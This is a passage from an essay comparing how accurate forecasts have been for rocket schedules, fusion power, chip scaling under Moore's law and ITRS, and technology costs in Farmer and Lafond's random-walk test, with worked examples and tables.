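| Falcon Heavy (SpaceX) | April 2011 | 2013 | February 2018 | About 150% |
| Ariane 6 (Europe) | December 2014 | 2020 | July 2024 | About 60% |
| New Glenn (Blue Origin) | September 2016 | 2020 | January 2025 | About 95% |

The Space Launch System should have been the easiest to forecast. Its engines and boosters came from the Shuttle, an approach Congress chose partly because the parts already existed. The rocket was six years late against the date in the original law. GAO's *NASA* (2024) puts the delay at four years, measured from a later baseline of November 2018. The rocket and its ground systems together cost $3.6 billion more than their baselines.

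Falcon Heavy also looked simple, since it is roughly three Falcon 9 first stages strapped together. SpaceX delivered it about four years late, but with better performance than it had promised. In 2011 it forecast a capacity of 53 tonnes to low orbit, and it later raised the figure to almost 64. Part of the delay came from improvements to the ordinary Falcon 9, which became powerful enough to launch many of the satellites that would have needed the bigger rocket, and Falcon Heavy flew only 11 times in its first seven years.

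Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket, is less mature. Elon Musk, who runs the company, said in September 2019 that Starship could reach orbit within six months. The complete vehicle first flew in April 2023 and broke up a few minutes after launch. Later test flights went much further, and SpaceX learned to catch the returning booster with arms on the launch tower. But the first crewed Moon landing under Artemis, which NASA originally planned for 2024, depends on steps nobody has done at this scale, such as transferring propellant between spacecraft in orbit.

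In July 2026, GAO reported that the propellant transfer and an uncrewed demonstration of the first lander were more than a year behind schedule. NASA now plans the landing for early 2028 and will choose between SpaceX's lander and Blue Origin's depending on which is ready. After its long delay, Blue Origin's New Glenn reached orbit on its first flight and landed a booster on its second.

Thus, even when the principle behind a rocket is completely established, its schedule can slip by half or more. The private companies' forecasts were no better than the governments', although a company may announce an ambitious date as much to attract customers and motivate its staff as to make a prediction. NASA's formal baselines deserve more weight as forecasts because they include reserves of time and money. IMAP launched early because its team didn't need all of its reserve.

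### When the doubters were wrong

Forecasts about rockets have sometimes been too pessimistic. After the Shuttle, many people in the industry concluded that reusing launch vehicles didn't save money. NASA's X-33 and X-34, experimental vehicles meant to lead to reusable launchers, gave them more evidence. NASA cancelled both because of technical problems and overruns after spending more than $1 billion, according to GAO's *NASA* (2010).

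In 2013 an executive at Arianespace, Europe's main launch company, said that SpaceX was selling a dream. Two years later, engineers at United Launch Alliance, its American rival, calculated that a booster would have to fly about ten times on average before recovering it paid off. This was reasonable when no liquid-fuelled booster from an orbital rocket had flown twice. SpaceX landed its first Falcon 9 booster in December 2015 and reused one for the first time in March 2017. By the end of 2025 one of its boosters had flown more than 30 times.

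The doubters had good evidence about the Shuttle, but they applied it to reusable rockets in general. The Shuttle was a crewed, winged spacecraft that returned from orbit, and technicians had to repair thousands of its fragile heat-resistant tiles after each flight. A Falcon 9 booster separates long before it reaches orbital speed, so its return is much gentler. As in Branwen's argument about alternative routes, the failure of one design was weak evidence that others would fail.

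Falcon 9 made 60 flights in 2022, more than the 48 a year that NASA had once promised for the Shuttle. NASA was therefore right that a mostly reusable launcher could fly about once a week, but this happened about forty years later than forecast and with a different vehicle.

### Getting built, getting built on time, and getting used

The easiest thing to forecast about a spacecraft has been whether it will be built. GAO lists 52 large NASA projects whose development ended between 2007 and 2026. NASA cancelled three, and two more launched but failed to reach orbit. The other 47, or about 90% of the list, went into space or otherwise began to work. That rate overstates the odds for a new proposal, because the list leaves out some projects that NASA abandoned early, such as the Ares I rocket, which GAO was still assessing in 2010. But once NASA has fixed a design and a budget, it nearly always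 gets a working machine, though usually late.

Cost and flight rate have been harder to forecast than dates, partly because they depend on what happens after the vehicle is built. To fly 48 times a year, the Shuttle needed enough satellites to launch, a workforce that could prepare an orbiter in days, and no accident that would ground the fleet. Rhodes and Chen, two NASA engineers, write that the agency has not predicted the lifetime costs of space transport systems well and has tried to control only their development costs.

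People could forecast the Shuttle's use well once they stopped relying on its design. In 2005, while the fleet was grounded after the loss of Columbia, Pielke assumed about four flights a year until retirement. His estimate, reported in *Total Tally of Shuttle Fleet Costs Exceed Initial Estimates*, was 134 flights over the Shuttle's lifetime, one fewer than the 135 it made.

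## How have forecasts of fusion power fared?

Rockets do eventually fly, though usually later than forecast. Physicists have been forecasting fusion power since the 1950s, but it has missed every deadline so far, and no fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to a grid.

A fusion reactor releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The easiest fuel to burn is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. In *Fusion*, the American physicist Richard Post (1971) wrote that a reactor has to heat the fuel to about 100 million degrees, keep it hot long enough to release more energy than the heating used, and turn that energy into electricity. At such temperatures, atoms separate into a plasma of loose nuclei and electrons, which would cool at once if it touched a wall. Most designs therefore hold the plasma in a magnetic field. The most common of these, the tokamak, is shaped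 like a doughnut. The main alternative uses lasers to crush a pellet of fuel so quickly that it burns before it can fly apart.

### Three finishing lines

Physicists measure progress by Q, the fusion energy that the fuel releases divided by the heating energy that goes into it. A plant with Q above 1 may still use more electricity than it makes, because heaters and turbines both waste energy.

Suppose the heaters draw 125 megawatts of electricity to deliver 50 megawatts to the plasma, and the turbines turn 40% of the reactor's heat into electricity. At a Q of 1, the reactor gives off 100 megawatts of heat, including the 50 that went in, and the turbines make 40 megawatts, less than a third of what the heaters draw. At a Q of 10, the turbines make 220 megawatts, which leaves 95 for the magnets, the pumps and the customers. The turbines would make enough electricity to power the heaters at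 a Q of about 5. An anonymous plasma physicist gives the same threshold for an optimised plant in *Your Book Review* (2022), an essay on Scott Alexander's blog.

A commercial plant also has to breed its own tritium, withstand years of neutron bombardment, run most of the time and compete on price. A forecast of "fusion" can refer to Q above 1, net electricity or a commercial plant, and these milestones may be decades apart.

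### From Bhabha to the 1970s

Homi Bhabha, an Indian physicist, made the first famous forecast in 1955, when he presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy. He predicted that somebody would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades, according to a history by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2008). TIME's *The Atomic Future* reported this as a forecast of useful electric power by 1975, and noted that Bhabha considered it conservative. When a journalist asked him a few years later how long it would now take, he kept to his original date, according to Modern Power Systems.

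The IAEA has since argued that Bhabha was right "in some sense", because tokamaks had confined hot plasma and produced neutrons within the 20 years he had predicted. That is a generous reading of his forecast. If he meant getting more energy out than was put in, that happened 47 years after his deadline, and if he meant generating electricity, it has still not happened. He had reasoned from nuclear fission, which went from the first reactor to working power stations in little more than a decade. But a fission reaction sustains itself at ordinary temperatures once there is enough uranium in the right arrangement, so fission engineers never had to confine a plasma.

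By the next conference, in 1958, forecasts were more cautious. The British physicist Peter Thonemann thought it might take ten years to reach break-even and at least ten more to learn whether an economic power station was feasible. John Cockcroft, who led Britain's atomic research, agreed. Earlier that year Cockcroft had told the press he was 90% certain that a British machine called Zeta had produced controlled fusion, but the neutrons he took as evidence turned out to have another cause.

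Later forecasters allowed more time. In 1968 David Rose of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, or between about 1993 and 2003 (Temming, *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*). Post, a self-described optimist, expected the first applications in the 1980s if budgets grew and researchers had five more years of good results in confining plasma. Rose was the most cautious of these forecasters about electricity, but even the late end of his range passed 23 years ago without fusion reaching the grid.

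### A date for every budget

In 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration, which then ran the US government's fusion research, published its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*. The plan set out five levels of effort, each with its own date for a demonstration reactor, a power plant that utilities could copy.

| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 until it runs, in 1978 dollars |
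|---|---|---|
| I. Steady research | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II. Moderate growth | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | About 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Between levels II and IV, faster schedules cost less overall because the government would pay for laboratories and staff for fewer years. The plan also allowed for different results from physics and engineering tests. At level III, the date ranged from 1995 to 2005 depending on the results by 1979. The planners thought that money could shift the date by about 15 years and that test results could shift it by about ten.

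In 1980 Congress passed a law that set a target of a demonstration fusion plant around the end of the century, but the government never carried it out. In 1990 an advisory panel proposed a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040, on condition that funding rose immediately (FPAC 1990). It did not, and no demonstration plant existed in 2025. Both forecasts were conditional and their conditions weren't met, so they don't count as errors in the way that Bhabha's forecast does.

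### Ignition and ITER

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser in California, is a better test because the government did pay for it. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, expected NIF to ignite a pellet around 2010. The laboratory's own campaign aimed for 2012. NIF achieved ignition in December 2022, when its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a pellet that released 3.15 megajoules, a Q of about 1.5. Dean had forecast a wait of about six years, but it took 18, about 200% longer.

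Doubters have been wrong too. In 2016, a US Department of Energy review questioned whether the National Ignition Facility (NIF) would ever ignite a fuel pellet in its existing form. A decade later, Tammy Ma of Livermore said in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* that it had done so ten times.

Ignition fell far short of net electricity. NIF's lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for the first ignition, about a hundred times the energy the pellet released. The lasers fire one to three times a day, while a power plant would need about ten shots a second, at least roughly 300,000 times as many.

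ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, should produce ten times as much fusion power as its heaters supply. It will not generate electricity. Its members have had to replace the schedule repeatedly since signing the agreement to build it.

| Schedule set in | First experiments | Wait at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 years |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 years |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 years |
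| 2024 | 2034 | 10 years |

ITER was therefore as far from its first experiments in 2024 as it had been in 2006. The last delay looks a little worse than it is, because the 2024 plan drops a brief early test and starts with a more complete machine, and the date for burning deuterium and tritium moved only from 2035 to 2039. ITER's budget also grew. It was about €5 billion at the start, and Physics Today's *How long is the fuse on fusion* put it at more than $10 billion when the target was still 2019.

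### Is fusion always 30 years away?

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested the old joke that fusion is 30 years away and always will be. For *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, they collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that mentioned how long fusion would take, and concluded that the joke was no longer true. The last column of the table below adds each expected wait to the year in question.

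| Year | Expected wait for a demonstration plant | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

The waits are points on a fitted curve, not averages of what researchers said in those years. Only one of the forecasts for a demonstration plant dates from before 2000, so the figure for 1992 depends heavily on a single sentence in a 1989 report.

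About a quarter of the entries in the data are versions of the joke itself. For example, the researchers counted "Fusion has been 50 years away since I was a boy" as a forecast of 50 years. They even counted a book that mentioned the saying in order to dispel it. They reasoned that a writer who repeats the joke probably shares the feeling behind it. That may be true, but the writer still hasn't estimated when fusion power will arrive.

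Straight-line fits show the expected wait falling by 2.5 years per decade for a demonstration plant and 4.3 years for a commercial one, but neither trend is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and 0.17). The curved fits are significant and show that researchers lost confidence until the early 2000s and then regained it.

Even a real fall in the expected wait would not make the forecasts accurate. If forecasters had the date right, the wait would shrink by ten years every decade. If it shrinks by only 2.5 years, the expected date moves 7.5 years later each decade. From 2012 to 2022 the implied date stays at 2040, as it would for a project on schedule. But this only shows that researchers stopped postponing the date, and nobody can check that date until 2040.

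### SPARC and Helion in 2026

Private companies now give the earliest dates for fusion power. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, founded in 2018, is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. The company began construction in 2021 and planned to finish in 2025. In August 2026 its chief executive said that SPARC was about 80% complete (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). Later that month the company expected to start operating it "in coming months", so SPARC will be about a year late at best. That delay would be roughly a quarter of the planned construction time, which is typical for spacecraft and much better than usual for fusion projects.

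*Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a post by the company's head of content, explains why CFS expects Q above 1. Outside physicists had mainly doubted that anyone could build SPARC's magnets, which use a new kind of superconductor. CFS has now tested 13 of the production magnets and found them nearly identical. Its engineers are designing for Q above 10, so SPARC could fall well short of that and still exceed 1. There are also two ways to exceed 1, either by running the magnets at full strength with a calmer plasma or by running them at lower strength with a plasma that has a hotter edge. CFS has an interest in sounding confident, but these claims can be checked because they are about parts that already exist.

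Helion, a company in Washington State, made bolder forecasts and has since weakened them. It once expected its Polaris prototype to demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. Neuhauser (2026) reports in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that the company now speaks only of "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while using far more power than it makes. Helion also removed from its website a prediction that its first commercial plant would produce electricity by 2028. It now says the plant will "begin initial operations" that year, without defining the phrase, and an executive said the plant would not reach its full 50 megawatts before 2029 or 2030.

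Two plasma physicists published papers in 2026 that question whether Helion's approach can work, even with more time. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't release enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. Karl Lackner found that the fuel's nuclei probably won't stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as Helion's design requires. Helion replies that it can recover energy more efficiently than they assume, and do so before the nuclei cool.

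In 2022, *Your Book Review* gave dated probabilities for several of these projects, which is rare in this field. It defined success as a Q above 5, sustained or repeated every second, and gave SPARC a 30% chance by 2025 and 70% by 2030, and ITER a 50% chance by 2035. SPARC missed the 2025 date, but that is little evidence about whether the 30% forecast was accurate. ITER is not currently scheduled to burn the fuel it needs for success until 2039.

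The author put the chance that some project would succeed by 2035 at 80%. The essay also gives separate odds for ITER, SPARC and four other companies. If the six were independent, the chance of at least one success by 2035 would be about 98%, so the author evidently expected them to share difficulties.

### Was it the money or the plasma?

Many fusion researchers blame the delays on underfunding. Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion centre, argues in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that budgets rose with the oil crisis of the 1970s, collapsed when oil became cheap, and for the next 20 years were too low to solve the necessary problems. *Your Book Review* points out that American funding fell below level I of the 1976 plan, at which a reactor might never be built.

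The 1990 panel's plan needed $620 million in 1996, but Congress provided $244 million. Dean, who had led the team behind the 1976 plan, records that Congress then had the main American tokamak shut down and withdrew the United States from ITER. The government had already mothballed a $372 million magnetic fusion machine at Livermore in 1986, as soon as construction finished.

Physicists also knew roughly what they needed to build. Under the 1976 plan, a reactor's plasma would have a radius of two to four metres and carry a current of about 10 million amperes. ITER's plasma will have a radius of two metres and carry 15 million. A standard measure of performance, the product of the plasma's density, temperature and confinement time, doubled every 1.8 years from 1970 to about 2000, growing roughly 100,000-fold. Growth then stopped because, according to *Your Book Review*, physicists had got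 as much as they could from medium-sized machines and no country would pay for a large one.

A lack of money can't explain the earlier failures, though. The first magnetic devices lost their plasma within microseconds because it slid sideways out of the field. After physicists fixed that, turbulence still let the plasma leak away in milliseconds, while a steady reactor needed to hold it for up to about a second. For years, experiments seemed to follow a rule that confinement got worse as the plasma got hotter, which would have made a reactor hopeless. In the late 1960s, Soviet physicists used a tokamak to confine plasma better than this rule allowed. A larger budget in 1955 might have produced this result sooner, but nobody could have scheduled it.

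Surprises continued after funding increased. American fusion budgets grew 15-fold in ten years around the oil crisis, and governments approved four large tokamaks before researchers had completed the groundwork, according to the Princeton physicist Dale Meade. The American tokamak was due to start in mid-1981 but started in December 1982, a schedule slip of about 30%. Its builders had hoped for a Q of 1, but it reached only about 0.3. The European one set the tokamak record of 0.67 in 1997. In the meantime, experimenters had found that a plasma holds its heat less well the more they heat it. In 1982 a German team accidentally discovered a state called H-mode, in which confinement is about twice as good. ITER's design depends on H-mode, which was unknown when the 1976 plan was written.

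NIF had the same difficulty. Its builders finished the laser in 2009, years late but working to specification. The fuel pellets then gave off far less energy than weapons designers had predicted with the best simulations in the world, because the pellets did not implode evenly. Physicists needed ten more years to work out why and correct it. In both cases, engineers forecast the machine much better than physicists forecast the plasma inside it.

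Ignorance of how plasma behaves explains most of the error in forecasts made before 1970, as well as NIF's decade-long delay. Lack of money explains most of the delay to tokamaks between about 1980 and 2006, although a well-funded programme would probably have missed the 1990s dates too, given how tokamak plasmas behaved. ITER's delays since then have been more like those of a spacecraft project, caused by faulty welds and cooling pipes, a pandemic, and the difficulty of fitting together components from dozens of countries.

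The argument that fusion has mainly lacked money can now be tested properly, because private investment has grown sharply. The Kleinman Center's *Bringing Fusion Energy to the Grid* reports a rise from $60 million in 2001–05 to $9.8 billion in 2021–25, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) alone has raised $4 billion. If funding was the main obstacle, tokamaks should produce more fusion power than is used to heat the plasma (a Q above 1) within a few years. Fusion companies estimate that together they need another $77 billion to reach the market, about as much as the government's 1976 plan, whose $15 billion would be about $75 billion in today's money.

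### Did fusion ever have a known path?

The 1976 planners listed the remaining work, as engineers do when the path is known. They identified 21 areas, four in physics and 17 in engineering, each with four stages of testing. Some of this work consisted of tasks, such as building a superconducting magnet, and an engineer can estimate how long those will take. But the list also included open questions. The planners still had to find out how confinement changes with temperature, for example, and they might have learned that the reactor wouldn't work.

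Specialists still disagree about how mature fusion is. In *Fusion power’s future*, Turchi (2022) places it in an early, exploratory stage where enthusiasm drives predictions more than facts do. He jokes that the reactor was 10 years away when the research was 10 years old, 20 years away when it was 20 years old, and so on.

Turchi's joke is close to a reasonable statistical forecast by someone who knows nothing about fusion. Suppose a forecaster assumes that the yearly chance of success is constant and initially treats every possible rate as equally likely. After *t* years of failure, the probability of waiting at least *s* more is *t*/(*t* + *s*), so the median remaining wait equals the time already spent. After 70 years, the 90% range for the remaining wait runs from about four years to more than 1,300. Fusion researchers know far more than this forecaster because they can predict how a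 machine of a given size should perform, and their predictions have been right more often since the 1990s.

The experts Gizmodo asked in 2026 named different obstacles. Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory in California pointed to the need for materials that can survive inside a reactor. Takeda, who co-founded a fusion company, said the hardest part was now getting magnets, tritium breeding, heat extraction and maintenance to work together, rather than plasma physics. Ma thought a great deal of scientific work remained. Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion startup, blamed funding.

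Fusion was breakthrough-dependent when Bhabha made his forecast, because nobody knew a magnetic arrangement that would hold a hot enough plasma. After the Soviet tokamak results, it had a partial path, good enough to plan machines but not to guarantee their performance. The path to a tokamak with a Q above 1 is now known, and SPARC's dates deserve about as much trust as those of a spacecraft with one or two immature parts. The date of a commercial plant still depends on experiments whose results nobody can calculate, because nobody has bred tritium at the rate the plant would need or exposed a reactor wall to years of full-strength neutrons.

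## Why were forecasts about computer chips so accurate, and where did they fail?

Fusion researchers repeatedly postponed their dates, but chip makers largely kept up with a forecast from 1965. That year Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted how many components (mostly transistors) manufacturers would put on a single chip in 1975.

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, based his forecast on the cost per component. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a flaw will ruin the whole chip. So at any time, the cost per component is lowest at a certain number of components. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore assumed it would keep doubling for ten years, which gave 65,000 by 1975.

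In 1965, Moore had a known engineering path as well as a trend. The trend rested on only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum, but he also checked that a chip with 65,000 components was physically possible. Engineers could already place transistors two-thousandths of an inch apart, so that many components would fit into about a quarter of a square inch. The wafers (thin discs of silicon) that factories cut into chips were an inch or more across. He didn't think getting more working chips from each wafer would take any new science, writing that "only the engineering effort is needed."

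Moore's forecast was about right for the most complex chips. Mollick (2006), a history of Moore's law, calls it quite accurate but also shows that Moore chose his evidence. When Moore updated his graph in 1975, he left out chips from 1965 to 1968, which would have fallen below the line, because he couldn't find any close to the limit of what factories could make. The forecast would also have overestimated the number of transistors in an ordinary processor by a factor of more than ten. Intel's 8080 microprocessor, released in 1974, had only about 5,000.

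### Moore's second forecast

By 1975, Moore no longer relied on the trend alone. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke down the causes of the growth in components per chip, which had increased about 65,000-fold since 1959. Chips had become 20 times larger in area, and finer lines let engineers fit 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these explain a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called cleverness, such as wasting less of the chip on the gaps between components.

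Moore predicted that by 1980 the number of components on a chip would double roughly every two years instead of every year. He expected chips to keep getting larger and lines to keep getting finer at the same rate as before. But he thought cleverer design could increase the number of components by no more than another factor of four, because a new type of memory, the charge-coupled device (CCD), already packed its components almost as tightly as possible. Without further gains from design, larger chips and finer lines would double the number about every 1.7 years.

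Moore correctly forecast the new rate of growth but overestimated how many components chips would have. He expected growth to slow over five years, but it slowed almost at once because CCD memories failed when natural background radiation caused errors in them. The new rate then lasted. Mollick fitted a curve to 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months.

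People also quote a version of Moore's law with a doubling every 18 months. According to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, Moore attributed this version to an Intel colleague, Dave House, who was talking about computer performance. Over 20 years, a quantity grows about a million-fold if it doubles every year, 10,000-fold if it doubles every 18 months, and 1,000-fold if it doubles every two years. Mollick argues that Moore's law looks like one accurate prediction only because people kept replacing it with a new version.

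### A timetable for the whole industry

A chip factory needs machines from many companies, and they all have to be ready at about the same time. For example, the makers of lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on wafers, need to know years in advance how fine the lines will be. In 1992 the American chip industry started a shared timetable, and in 1998 it invited Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to join. The timetable became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which looked 15 years ahead. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2003) lists 936 contributors to that year's edition, 181 of them from suppliers of equipment and materials.

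The roadmap's tables gave target values by year for hundreds of properties, such as the width of the finest lines. Colours showed whether engineers knew how to reach each value. White and yellow meant they had a solution that would work in a factory. Red meant they didn't, and people in the industry called the red area the "Red Brick Wall". Kahng (2002), a contributor to the roadmap, alternatively defined a red brick as anything that requires billions of dollars of research.

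A red cell gave a number and a year for something nobody yet knew how to make. ITRS told readers to treat these numbers as warnings rather than targets. It expected the industry to reach some late, after a breakthrough, and never to reach others.

The roadmap's forecasts were partly self-fulfilling. Its contributors asked what the industry would have to develop to stay on Moore's law, and suppliers could then design their machines to be ready by the dates in the roadmap's tables. Craig Barrett, then Intel's chief executive, said in 2002 that everyone at the company expected to keep pace with the law and did not accept growing complexity as an excuse for falling behind.

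Chip companies also tried to beat the roadmaps' dates to get ahead of their rivals, which made the early editions too cautious. The 1994 edition expected line widths to shrink by 30% every three years, but in the late 1990s manufacturers achieved that about every two years, according to ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003).

Coordination can't explain all of the accuracy, though, because the same experts used the same process to make some very bad forecasts. The table compares four of their 2003 forecasts for 2018 with what the industry achieved.

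| | Forecast for 2018 | Achieved by 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the spacing between the finest wires in a processor | 21 nanometres | 20 nanometres |
| Length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches it | 7 nanometres | More than 15 nanometres |
| Clock speed | 53 GHz | 5 GHz |
| Diameter of the wafers in the most advanced factories | 450 mm | 300 mm |

The first forecast, made 15 years ahead, was almost exactly right. Almost no spacecraft team has forecast as accurately, even over a much shorter period. The third forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

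### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock speed, measured in GHz, is how many billion steps it can take per second. Clock speeds had risen quickly for decades, and at first the roadmap's forecasts were slightly too low. The 1999 edition forecast 2.1 GHz for 2001, which chip makers were reaching, and 4.15 GHz for 2005, according to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001). The 2003 edition forecast higher speeds.

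| Year | Forecast in 1999 | Forecast in 2003 | Intel's fastest desktop processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 2.9 GHz | 3.0 GHz | 3.2 GHz |
| 2004 | 3.5 GHz | 4.2 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2005 | 4.15 GHz | 5.2 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2009 | – | 12.4 GHz | About 3.6 GHz |
| 2018 | – | 53 GHz | 5.0 GHz |

The forecast for 2005 got worse as the date came closer, because the experts raised it after several years of rapid progress. It was about 9% too high six years ahead and 37% too high two years ahead. The roadmap's figure is for the fastest small circuits on a chip, so it isn't quite the speed a manufacturer advertises, but the two were nearly equal in 2003.

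The problem was heat. In 1965 Moore had argued that smaller circuits could run faster without using more power per unit of area. This worked as long as engineers could lower the voltage each time they shrank the transistors. By about 2005 they couldn't lower it much further, because very small transistors leak current even when switched off. A chip at 10 GHz would have been too hot to use in an ordinary computer, so manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip instead.

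Moore's law continued to hold for the number of transistors, but many people had been using it to forecast speed. Forecasters correctly predicted how much smaller the wires would get, but wrongly assumed that speed would increase accordingly. Programs that could use only one processor at a time no longer got faster at the old rate.

### New lithography and larger wafers

Two other failures came from projects with fairly well-known engineering paths. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints finer lines by using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the machines it was meant to replace. ElectroIQ (2011), a trade publication, forecast that manufacturers would try introducing it in the next year or two. Samsung and TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for others, didn't begin using it for mass production until 2018 and 2019. The principle was sound,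 but for years engineers couldn't make the light bright enough to print wafers at a profitable speed.

This delay slowed Moore's law surprisingly little, because engineers found other ways to print fine lines. They put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, but a single exposure still couldn't print lines much narrower than about 34 nanometres. They printed narrower lines by splitting the pattern into two or more steps, with each set of lines in the gaps left by the one before, which was slow and expensive but worked. A forecast of line widths would therefore have been nearly right, even if the forecaster was badly wrong about when EUV would arrive.

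The industry never introduced 450 mm wafers. In 2003 the ITRS forecast that factories would need them by 2011 or 2012, and by 2011 the plan was for a pilot line in 2015. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm one, so it should make each chip cheaper. Making the larger wafers required no new discovery, but companies had to agree on who would pay. Suppliers would have had to redesign nearly every machine in the factory for the few chip makers rich enough to buy them. Chip makers and suppliers put the project aside in the mid-2010s, and the most advanced factories still used 300 mm wafers in 2026.

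### Is Moore's law ending?

People have been predicting the end of Moore's law for most of its history. Mollick records that the industry expected ordinary optical lithography to stop being useful by the mid-1980s, and some companies developed expensive replacements for it. In the 2001 edition of the ITRS roadmap, most of the red areas, which marked requirements with no known manufacturing solution, were no more than five years away, and the experts saw a possible barrier to further progress around 2005 or 2006. Two years later, they reported that research had postponed some of these difficulties.

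One of those red areas concerned the layer of insulation under a transistor's gate, which had to get thinner with each generation and was already only a few atoms thick. Semiconductor Digest reported that the cells for this layer would be red from 2005 until someone developed a suitable "high-k" material, which can be thicker but has the same electrical effect. Intel started selling processors with a hafnium-based material of this kind in 2007. The trend continued even though the engineers of 2001 knew what kind of material they needed but not which one would work in a factory.

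More recent predictions of a slowdown have done better. Intel planned to introduce its "10-nanometre" process in 2016 but didn't make it in large volumes until 2019. (These names no longer refer to the size of anything on the chip.) TSMC said its "2-nanometre" process, which entered mass production in late 2025, would fit about 15% more transistors into the same area than the process it had introduced two years earlier. At Moore's 1975 rate, the number would have doubled in that time.

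Growth in the number of transistors on the largest chips has held up better. A Pentium processor had nearly 5 million in 1995, according to the Computer History Museum. Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI processor from 2024, has 208 billion on two pieces of silicon, or 104 billion each. The number on one piece therefore doubled about every two years for 29 years. This comparison overstates recent progress, because each piece of Blackwell is much larger than a Pentium. Each is about as large as a lithography machine can print at once, which is why Nvidia joined two together.

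By 2026, growth in transistor density had slowed sharply, but the number of transistors in a product still roughly followed Moore's law. The last edition of the industry's forecast, ITRS, came out in 2016, and its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), also covers the complete systems that chips go into.

### A test on 53 technologies

Chips could be an exception, picked out afterwards because their trend happened to last. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the method on 53 technologies whose costs had fallen, including chemicals, solar panels, televisions, beer and DNA sequencing. They chose various dates in the past, forecast costs up to 20 years ahead from each date using only the previous six years of costs, and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what had happened.

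They modelled cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

The shocks are permanent. If a shortage raises the cost this year, the forecast for every later year goes up too, and the cost has no tendency to return to its old trend line. Errors therefore accumulate. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift, and *τ* is the horizon in years, then the expected squared error of the forecast is

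*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks, which no one can foresee. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, and it grows faster because a small error in the yearly rate adds up every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon equals the length of the record.

Suppose a technology's cost has been falling by 0.10 a year in log terms (about 9.5%), with random yearly shocks that have a standard deviation of 0.15, and a forecaster has 20 years of data. Over ten years the log of the cost should fall by 1, so the median forecast is e⁻¹, or 37% of today's cost. The expected squared error of the log forecast is 0.15² × (10 + 100/20) = 0.3375, and its square root is 0.58. The 95% range extends 1.96 times that amount on either side of the log forecast, or from 12% to 115% of today's cost. The table repeats the calculation for other horizons.

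| Horizon | Median cost, as a share of today's | 95% range | Chance that the cost is higher than today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 67% to 122% | 26% |
| 5 years | 61% | 29% to 126% | 9% |
| 10 years | 37% | 12% to 115% | 4% |
| 20 years | 14% | 2% to 87% | 2% |

The further ahead a forecaster in this position looks, the less sure they are of the exact cost, but the more sure they are that it will be lower. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the top of the range of likely costs is about 40 times the bottom, but there is only a 2% chance that the technology will have become more expensive.

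The real errors were larger than this simple version predicts. Shocks tend to be correlated from year to year, so one year of unusually slow progress is often followed by another. Farmer and Lafond had to include this correlation to match the observed errors, and it roughly doubled the expected squared error. This widens the ten-year range in the example to between 8% and 169% of today's cost. The corrected formula matched well how errors grew over horizons of one to 20 years. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but the bias wasn't statistically significant for forecasts of up to 11 years.

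Their test has one important weakness. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no significant fall over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which technologies to drop. The results therefore show how well trends can be forecast for technologies that keep improving, but are less useful for recognising those technologies in advance.

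### Solar panels

Farmer and Lafond also forecast future solar module prices. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their price had been falling by about 10% a year. They expected this decline to continue, with only about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. For 2024, their method gives a median of $0.27 per watt in 2013 dollars and a 95% range of about $0.06 to $1.24.

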